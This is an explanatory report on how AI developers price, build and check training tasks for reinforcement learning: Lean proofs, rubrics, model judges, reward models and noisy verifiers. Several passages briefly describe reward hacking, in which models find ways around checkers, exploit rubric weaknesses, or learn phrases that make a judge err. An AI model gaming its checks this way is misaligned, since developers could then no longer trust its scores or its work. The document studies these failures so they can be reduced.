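Vendors seldom publish prices. The best figures come from an Epoch AI newsletter published around the beginning of 2026. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people for it at AI developers and companies that build environments. Several interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a very complex software task can cost $20,000. The table divides these prices among the attempts a model makes at one task.

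| Price of the task | Setup cost per check, 64 attempts | Setup cost per check, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3.13 | $0.63 |
| $1,000 | $15.63 | $3.13 |
| $2,000 | $31.25 | $6.25 |
| $20,000 | $312.50 | $62.50 |

Even the most expensive task costs less per check than an $86 expert review if it is used for 320 attempts, but over three times as much as the review if it is used for only 64. A developer who expects to use such a task once would therefore spend less by hiring the expert.

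Imitation software costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. But one copy can support hundreds of tasks. If the $300,000 copy supports 300 tasks and the model attempts each task 320 times, the copy adds about $3 per check. Developers can also reuse it for later models.

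Two founders told Barber and Denain that buying a task exclusively costs four to five times as much as buying one the vendor can also sell to competitors. For coding tasks, part of the cost is the code itself. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors spend heavily on companies' private repositories, which contain both the bugs and the engineers' fixes. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their code.

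Newer prices are harder to determine. *The data industry is still immature*, a blog post, cites a report that Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million on a single environment. The figure is second-hand, and an environment can contain one task or hundreds, so it doesn't show that the price per task has risen. ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI developers, but environments are only part of that.

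Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that they look for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never solves might be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Some buyers still want a few tasks with a pass rate of zero, since the model may be able to learn from them later in the run. Once the pass rate reaches around 70 per cent, a developer may retire the task and move on to harder ones.

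The people Barber and Denain interviewed named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may have a language model write the task for them. A checker also usually needs many rounds of repair before models stop finding ways around it. The vendors have a reason to stress how hard good tasks are to make, but researchers at AI developers, which buy the tasks, said much the same.

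### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks to AI developers, argued in August 2025 that its customers should pay more for each one. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, its founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) start from what a developer spends on computing when a model practises a task. They assume that an attempt will soon average 500,000 tokens, that a million tokens cost $15 (the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time), and that the model makes 64 attempts:

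500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task per run

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400. They argue that it then makes little sense to save money by using a $100 task that teaches the model badly. They expected developers to spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year and to move away from tasks generated by programs or low-paid contractors.

The argument depends on how much computing a typical task uses. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all $100 tasks are faulty, compared with a tenth of all $1,000 tasks, and that the developer discovers the faults only after training. If computing costs $2,400 per task, each sound task costs $5,000 in total when the developer buys the $100 tasks and about $3,800 when it buys the $1,000 tasks. If computing costs $70 per task, the $100 tasks cost less, at $340 per sound task compared with about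 $1,200.

The $2,400 looks high for an average task. Erdil and colleagues say their group size of 64 comes from the DeepSeek-R1 run, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes groups of 16, which would reduce the total to $600. Their figure of 500,000 tokens is also a forecast, and they estimated about 100,000 for leading developers' tasks at the time.

Ryan Greenblatt, who writes about AI forecasting, agreed with the direction of the argument in the comments on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), but thought it overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. He argued that developers train on many smaller tasks that need fewer tokens, and that the price charged to customers may be three times what the computing costs the developer. He also expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing for RL, because buying more computing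 is much easier than quickly expanding the supply of good environments. He found it more plausible that a few of the best tasks would be as expensive as Mechanize predicted.

Reflection AI's training run fits Greenblatt's view better. Its 10,500 GPUs produced over 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks in four weeks, or about 100 attempts and seven GPU-hours per task. Even at an assumed $10 per GPU-hour, computing would cost roughly $70 per task. Buying every task at $1,000 would have cost nearly a billion dollars. The company found vendors' tasks good but expensive, and built its own pipelines to generate tasks at the scale it needed.

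Reflection AI agreed with Mechanize that bad tasks are harmful, and it threw away most of the several million tasks it started with. Mechanize expected developers to get quality by paying skilled people more for each task, but Reflection AI got much of it by generating more tasks than it needed and filtering them. Mechanize's prices could still be worth paying for a run with longer attempts, or in a field where programs can't generate realistic tasks.

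### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an automatic checker can be almost free of error. A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and gives *m* + *n* as the number whose double is their sum. The kernel then checks that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which follows from a rule already in Lean's library. If any step is missing, the proof fails. The kernel applies the same check whether the author is a professor or a half-trained model, so its result can serve directly as a reward.

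The kernel could contain a bug, or a proof could rest on an unnoticed extra assumption. A more common danger is a theorem statement that doesn't match what its author meant. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because those can't be negative. Someone who forgets this while translating a problem may produce a statement that is false or much easier to prove than the original. A person who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement, though this usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

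Translating an existing proof into a form a computer can check can take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, referees could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, and his team finished in 2014, after more than a decade. Formal checks can also be slow to run. One part of this one took about 5,000 processor-hours, according to the team's account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017).

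Training avoids most of this translation because the model writes its proofs directly in the formal language, so only the problems need translating. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof. Many of those statements may not match the original problems, but this does little harm in training because the model can still practice on them and the kernel still checks its proofs correctly.

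The translation matters again when people want to use the results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unpublished model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many, but not all, come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned, according to The Next Web, that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If a mathematician needs a week to check one such manuscript, checking a hundred would take about two working years. Even when a theorem has been formally checked, someone has to judge whether it is new and important.

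### Searching for a better score

Developers can also use an automatic checker without training the model. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, starts with a program and a scoring function that the user supplies. A language model with fixed weights proposes changes to the program, the function scores each new version, and some of the best versions go into the prompts for later proposals.

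The score also ranks unsuccessful versions, so the search can advance in small steps. One search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method, which dated from 1969. Another search, scored by a simulation of Google's data centres, found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

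A search can use slower checks than a training run because it has to solve only one problem. According to Novikov and colleagues, a single AlphaEvolve evaluation can take hours, and thousands of proposals can be enough, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, used millions. But the model learns nothing lasting from the search, so the next problem needs new checks. It also needs its own scoring function, and nobody knows how to write one for a legal brief.

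## Model judges and rubrics as substitutes for expert checking

A language model can grade a legal brief in seconds, even though nobody can write a scoring program for one. Experts need to supply only some examples, criteria or model answers, which the grader applies to every attempt. If experts make 5,000 judgments at $86 each for a training run of 512,000 attempts, their work costs 84 cents per attempt, compared with $86 if they judged every one. The saving is useful only if the grader's verdicts are good enough to learn from, and OpenAI's automated grader for professional tasks agreed with experts only 66 per cent of the time.

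### Learning to predict a preference

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. For a request *x* and an output *y*, this number *r*(*x*, *y*) is the predicted quality of the output. The training data are pairs of outputs that somebody has compared. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

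loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *y*₁ is the output the person preferred, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability of that preference. If the reward model gives two drafts of a contract the same score, the probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred draft two points higher, the probability rises to 88 per cent and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores that draft two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs that it got badly wrong.

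The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score for a request would leave it unchanged. GRPO's updates wouldn't change either, because GRPO subtracts the group average. The scores can therefore rank drafts, but they don't measure whether any of them is good enough to send to a client.

### Can a model learn to judge work it can't do?

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

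They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. In one version, the score came from the model's own probabilities:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(probability of *y* now / probability of *y* before training)

where β is a fixed number. The same network could therefore both judge routes and write them. On new networks, it scored the valid route higher 99.3 per cent of the time, but it never managed to write a valid route itself. An ordinary reward model with a separate scoring layer judged correctly 98.0 per cent of the time.

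Razin and colleagues also prove that this is possible in general, because the score depends on how much training *changed* a response's probability. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a valid route. If training triples the probability of each valid route and leaves the invalid ones almost unchanged, every valid route will outscore every invalid one. The model will still write a valid route only about three times in a billion.

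A model can learn to judge a task without learning to do it, but judging isn't necessarily easier than doing for every kind of work. A route, unlike a marketing plan, contains everything needed to check it, and a program had labelled the routes without error.

Reward models that score answers using their own probabilities did worse than ordinary reward models in tests where researchers paraphrased or translated everyday chatbot answers. Training such a reward model to score one answer higher could leave the score of a differently worded answer unchanged, or lower it. This is a serious weakness in RL, where the model being trained constantly writes answers that nobody has compared. Other reward models can also learn the wrong thing from comparisons, such as a preference for long or neatly formatted answers.

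### Grading with a rubric

A rubric like PaperBench's can also supply rewards for training. Once experts have written and weighted the criteria, a model judge marks each one 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share met:

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and *c*ⱼ is its mark. A test suite that returns pass or fail is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

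*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a standard formula, 40 × 65 × 0.3, to get 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical quantity). It then recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

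The table applies the rubric to two invented answers, using the weights from the researchers' training runs. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
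| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation before reducing the dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs cautious treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't give the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.7/5.3 = 0.32** | **3.6/5.3 = 0.68** |

Answer A recommends over five times the reference dose but receives almost half as much reward as Answer B. If all the answers in a GRPO group make the same mistake, training will reinforce the one that presents the mistake best. A developer could avoid this by giving no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion.

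Language models can write the rubrics instead of experts. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write them for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, mostly from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. They also carry over mistakes in the source material. One chemistry question is about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and its rubric requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility.

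### What rubrics do to training

Gunjal and colleagues used the rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, judged them. One experiment used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The researchers trained the model on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on another 1,000.

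| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without RL | 20.4% |
| RL, with an overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, with a mark for how well the answer compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, with a rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, with a rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| RL, with a rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

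Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the bare mark improved the result by about eight points, and adding both improved it by twelve. The model-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as the doctors' rubrics, so one good answer per question may be all the expert help a developer needs. At $361, OpenAI's figure for having a professional do a task, that answer would add about $23 per check over 16 attempts and less than $6 over 64.

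In the rubric runs in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than using the weighted sum of the criteria. The weights may not matter much. In a separate comparison, removing the labels that rated each criterion's importance raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Using the same general rubric for every question also worked less well, because it left out each question's specific requirements.

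GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, mostly avoids this problem because it has an answer key. Training with the best rubric method raised GPQA Diamond scores by 7 per cent in relative terms over training on marks given without a rubric, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench. Rubrics did improve training, but the HealthBench figure may overstate how much.

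### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric criterion no longer helps distinguish good attempts from bad ones once nearly every attempt meets it. A model may also learn to satisfy the criterion's wording without doing what the rubric's author wanted. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises the rubric as the model learns.

After each batch, a language model reads every attempt and reports what went wrong, whether the attempt exploited a weakness in the rubric, and what the model being trained should learn next. Another model summarises these reports. The system then checks summaries of recent batches and records of similar problems from earlier in the run, and decides whether to tighten the rubric, make it harder or leave it alone. It can add, delete, reword, merge, split or reweight criteria. The records help it avoid repeating a change that already failed.

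Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for up to 400 updates, which raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 35.0 to 41.6 per cent. Training with Gunjal and colleagues' fixed rubrics raised it to 37.6, and the best competing method to 38.8. The model's score also rose from 22.7 to 36.0 on HealthBench, where the best competitor reached 33.0, and from 45.2 to 60.4 on WritingBench, where the best competitor reached 56.9.

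A further experiment tested whether the rubric has to keep changing:

| Rubric used in training | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rubric, never revised | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised using only the current batch | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final rubric from an AMARIS run, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised throughout by AMARIS | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

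Most of the improvement came from the better rubric that the revisions produced. A model trained on the finished rubric from the start did almost as well as one whose rubric changed throughout, and the remaining differences are smaller than the variation Wu and colleagues found when they tested the same model repeatedly. A developer could therefore make the revisions once and reuse the finished rubric, at least for similar models.

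Revising the rubric takes an average of 676 seconds per update, mostly spent analysing individual attempts. If training waits for the revisions, a run takes about 92 per cent longer, or 146 hours. If the revisions happen in the background, the run takes about 80 hours, 5 per cent longer than with a fixed rubric. The rubric is then sometimes one version out of date, but this made little difference to the scores. The revisions still use 2.7 million tokens per update, or over a billion in a 400-update run.

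### Judging code without running it

Some software projects have no useful tests, and others are hard to get running. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with a model judge that reads the code.

The judge receives a bug report, a reference patch known to fix the bug, and the patch it has to assess. It first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. A separate agent investigates each question by searching the project's files, which it can read but not change. The judge then uses the agents' findings to decide whether the patch works. The reward is the probability the judge gives to "correct" divided by the total it gives to "correct" and "incorrect". In RL, the researchers average several of these scores for each patch for greater stability.

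Reading the surrounding code helps a model judge recognise a correct patch that looks different from the reference. One patch for the plotting library matplotlib fixed a colour bug with a short condition, whereas the reference patch introduced a new variable. DeepSWE Verifier, a judge that doesn't inspect the project, scored the working patch at 0.035, while Dockerless scored it at 0.996 after its agents confirmed that the fix covered both axes of the plot.

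Zeng and colleagues trained the judge on 3,700 bugs for which tests had already shown which patches worked. A stronger model investigated patches for these bugs, and the judge learned to imitate the investigations whose verdicts matched the test results. The method therefore still needs tests, but only during training.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct patch higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Dockerless scored 81.0 per cent on patches for Python projects and 72.1 per cent on a set covering several languages. On the same two sets, DeepSWE Verifier scored 66.7 and 62.9, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 75.9 and 59.5. Dockerless still scored 78.3 on the Python patches when it asked no questions, so investigation accounts for a small part of its accuracy.

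An AUC of 81 means the judge ranks about one pair in five wrongly. The judge was still accurate enough to train a 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers collected 16,000 attempts, kept the 4,000 that the judge rated highest, and trained the model to imitate them. They then continued with RL, using three sources of reward. The figures are percentages of tasks solved on three bug-fixing benchmarks.

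| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Imitation of attempts chosen by Dockerless | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| The same, then RL with DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| The same, then RL with Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| The same, then RL with real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Imitation accounts for most of the gain on the two harder benchmarks. The choice of attempts mattered, since training on all 16,000 gave no improvement over the starting model.

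RL with Dockerless did nearly as well as RL with real tests, but RL with real tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points at this stage, which left little room for a difference. The agents in the test-based run could also use a working copy of each project, so the two runs differed in more than the reward. The comparison with DeepSWE Verifier is more informative because RL with this less accurate judge brought no gain on any of the three benchmarks. This shows that a judge can be better than guessing and still not be good enough to train on.

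Dockerless saves setup work, because nobody has to get each project running, but it doesn't save time on the check itself. Attempts took an average of 2,308 seconds, while checks took between 41 and 180 seconds depending on the source of the reward. Dockerless was the slowest of the three sources, and its check made up 7.2 per cent of the total time per attempt. Zeng and colleagues still need a reference patch for every bug, so they can't use the method for work that nobody has done before.

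### Asking questions about a picture

Vague judgments cause a similar problem in image generation. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a model judge to score two pictures made from the description "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". Only one picture showed the bench partly hidden, but both scored 0.848, so the pair would have provided no training signal for GRPO. When they instead asked the judge whether the tree partially hid the bench, its probability of answering yes was 0.592 for the wrong picture and 0.914 for the right one.

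Before training, they had a language model break each of 19,500 descriptions into yes-or-no questions. The questions have to concern something visible, so a request for hot coffee might lead to the question of whether steam is rising from the cup. Some questions are about the content of the picture and others about its quality, such as whether objects have complete shapes. For each picture, the judge's probabilities of answering yes give an average for each group of questions, and

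reward = √(content average × quality average)

A picture that scores 0.9 for content and 0.1 for quality gets 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. Multiplying the content and quality averages makes it harder for a picture to make up for a serious failure in one with a high score in the other, as Answer A could in the medical example.

Huang and colleagues used this reward to train Bagel, an open model that generates text and images. The table compares the reward with an overall score from the same judge and with two reward models trained on human preferences. TIIF-Bench and GenEval both test how well images match their descriptions.

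| Reward used in training | TIIF-Bench, short descriptions | TIIF-Bench, long descriptions | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 (human preferences) | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward (human preferences) | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Overall score from the judge | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Separate questions | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

Every reward improved results on short descriptions, but only the one using separate questions also improved the other two results. Using probabilities instead of plain yes-or-no answers accounts for part of this difference, since plain answers gave 78.9 on long descriptions and 84.0 on GenEval. A version of the model trained to correct its own pictures also improved at editing images, from 6.52 to 7.08 on a benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades, although this training didn't include editing.

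These benchmarks favour questions about content. Reward models such as HPSv3 predict which picture people will like, and a user who cares more about beauty than about matching every detail of the description might prefer pictures from a model trained with them, so the experiment doesn't settle which method makes better art.

Each update used 448 pictures, and the judge answered several questions about each one. Huang and colleagues say that running the judge in the background can make the wait negligible, though they give no timings with this claim. The setup is cheap either way, because the language model writes the questions once and no expert has to look at the pictures.

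### Combining several checkers

A task often has some requirements a program can check and others that need judgment. In *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of check to train models to follow detailed instructions. If a user asks for a friendly reply of fewer than 100 words, a program counts the words and a language model judges the tone. RL with the combined reward improved the models' scores on several instruction-following tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes another study that used fixed checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either reward alone.

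When no program can do any of the checking, a developer can combine several model judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 existing judges and reward models. Some are much more accurate than others, so Weaver gives them different weights. Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and accepts an answer, while two others are each right 60 per cent of the time and reject it. A majority vote would reject the answer, but if half of all answers are correct and the judges' errors are independent, the odds are 9 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 4 to 1 that it is correct.

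Finding out how accurate each judge is would normally require many answers that people have already checked. Weaver estimates it mainly from how often the judges agree. In a simple case, where half the answers are correct and judges make independent errors equally often on good and bad answers, two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Three judges form three pairs, and how often each pair agrees gives three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees 68 per cent of the time and the judges are better than chance, each must be 80 per cent accurate. Weaver uses a more general version of this calculation and needs correct labels for only about 1 per cent of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often answers are right.

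Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a language model write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The model's first answer was correct 68.4 per cent of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer raised this to 72.2 per cent, and choosing with Weaver raised it to 87.7 per cent. A perfect judge would have reached only 91.9 per cent, because for some questions none of the 100 answers was correct.

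The calculation works less well when judges make the same mistakes, because their agreement makes them look accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more judges brought smaller and smaller gains, and they suggest shared errors on hard questions as a reason.

Weaver runs 33 judges on each answer, so checking 100 answers to a question takes 3,300 checks. To reduce this, the researchers trained a small 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. The small model kept about 98 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and, by their estimate, cut the computation needed for checking by 99.97 per cent. Its training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so it might do less well on unfamiliar work.

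Weaver has improved only the choice among finished answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest using it to label data for RL, but they didn't use it to train a model to write better answers. A judge that picks well from 100 answers helps only when a model generates all 100, whereas training can improve the first answer.

### Checking work against its sources

For long professional tasks, a judge may need to redo some of the work. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had models produce ten versions of each document, spreadsheet or program, then gave the same model tools to investigate them. The judge could open the source files, repeat calculations and run code, but it had no reference answer or rubric.

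Agreement between the ten versions was not a reliable sign that a value was correct. On APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, when all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's versions agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34 per cent of the time. When the versions disagreed, at least one had the correct value 74 per cent of the time, but the most common value was correct only 47 per cent of the time.

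VeriHarness handles agreement and disagreement between versions separately. In one example, two versions of a report give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and another gives 120 million. An investigation of the disagreement shows that the lower figure comes from a draft that the final accounts replaced. A second investigation, which checks for errors shared by all the versions, shows that the amount should be in euros. The model then compares the findings, chooses the best version and corrects its figure to 120 million euros.

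Across five benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored an average of 49.6 with a single attempt. Using VeriHarness to choose one of ten versions raised the score to 53.7, and correcting the chosen version raised it to 56.1. The corresponding scores for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were 47.2, 51.6 and 53.4. Always picking the best version would have given about 63 for either model. The improvement from selection also depended on VeriHarness's instructions about what to look for. When the judge had only the files and tools, the improvement was about half as large.

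The judge was worst at detecting shared errors. In about 70 per cent of the cases it missed on APEX-Agents, it confirmed a correct intermediate result but didn't check the later step that contained the mistake. Zhang and colleagues improved the instructions by letting the model study its failures on practice tasks, along with the grader's comments. When the model started with no instructions, this raised its score on new APEX-Agents tasks by 11 points. One lesson the model recorded was that repeating a calculation and getting the same result as the other versions doesn't prove the result is right.

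VeriHarness improves the choice and repair of finished work, but it hasn't been used to train the model that produces the work. GRPO needs a score for every attempt, while VeriHarness produces one corrected version and a record of which claims the evidence supports. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to turn those records into a reward. The computing would also be expensive. The roughly 26,000 attempts in their experiments cost over $100,000, or about $4 each, so ten attempts at a task would cost about $40 before any checking.

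## What happens when a cheap check is wrong

A checker that is wrong one time in five may still be worth using, or it may ruin the model it trains, depending mainly on whether the model can influence when the checker makes a mistake. If the mistakes are random, the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing. If a certain phrase or style causes them, training teaches the model to use that phrase or style.

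### Random mistakes

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong attempt with probability *a* (the false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability *b* (the false-negative rate). A wrong attempt then earns an average reward of *a*, and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. If *r* is the chance that an attempt is correct,

expected reward = (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*(1 − *b*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*r*

The *a* at the front is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. That leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, correct attempts get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker.

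The random variation in each reward stays about the same size, and averaging over *n* attempts divides it by √*n*. Training therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)² times as many attempts to make up for the weaker signal. In the example that is 1/0.7², or about twice as many. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but this rescales the signal and noise together, so it doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed.

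Using twice as many cheap checks usually still costs far less than using expert ones. If an attempt costs 76 cents and a cheap check costs $1, roughly twice as many of both cost about $3.60, compared with almost $87 for one attempt and an $86 review by an expert who never errs. A terrible checker, with error rates *a* and *b* both at 0.4, needs 25 times as many attempts, but even that would cost only $44. If both rates are 0.5, the checker is no better than a coin toss, and no number of attempts will help.

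All this assumes that the check's errors don't depend on how an attempt is written. For example, a long wrong attempt must be no more likely to pass than a short wrong one.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens over a whole run under this assumption. The model learns if 1 − *a* − *b* is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative, because the checker then favours wrong answers. The paper's programming experiments with artificial errors showed the same boundary. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the type of error mattered too. With 1 − *a* − *b* at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

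### Correcting for a known error rate

Training software can allow for a check's error rates if the developer knows them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this.

Their backward correction replaces each reward with

(reward − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If a check passes 10% of wrong attempts (*a* = 0.1) and fails 20% of correct ones (*b* = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Correct attempts then average 1 and wrong ones 0. Dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* enlarges the noise as well as the signal, so training becomes unstable when 1 − *a* − *b* is small.

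Their forward correction requires only *b*. It gives each pass a weight of *b* and each fail a weight of *b* − 1, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A correct attempt passes 80 per cent of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while a wrong attempt's is −0.7. The model therefore improves by making wrong attempts less likely. Cai and colleagues use both corrections in place of GRPO's advantage, which compares each reward with its group and so would cancel any fixed shift or stretch of the rewards.

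In mathematics experiments with artificial errors at these rates, both corrections did better than uncorrected training and came close to training with perfect rewards.

The researchers also tried a real checker, a program that compares final answers with a key and rejects some correct ones because of their format. They estimated *b* by having a small model recheck a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the program accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and the model rechecks 40 of the 400 rejected ones and finds 15 correct. That suggests about 150 of the 400 are correct, so *b* is roughly 150/750, or 20 per cent. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

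| Model | Before RL | Program's verdicts | Judge's verdicts | Program, with the judge overturning some rejections | The same, with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

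Using the judge's verdicts as the reward gave the worst result for every model and left Llama worse than before training. The same judge was useful for estimating an error rate, although the correction added only 1.4 to 2.4 points over the program alone.

Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections when their assumption was false, by setting the false negative rate at 45 per cent for some answer formats and 5 per cent for others. Uncorrected training lowered the smaller Qwen model's average from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. So the corrections can still work when the error rate depends somewhat on how an answer is written. But Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested them against false positives that a model can exploit.

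### How much noise can training tolerate?

Some recent results are reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and added errors to the rewards. With error rates of up to 20 per cent, the model finished within one percentage point of a model trained on clean rewards. At 30 per cent, it finished within about two points. They caution that the true losses could be larger and that their results don't establish a general threshold.

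The limit varies a lot between models. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a Qwen model rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark even with rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30 per cent reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

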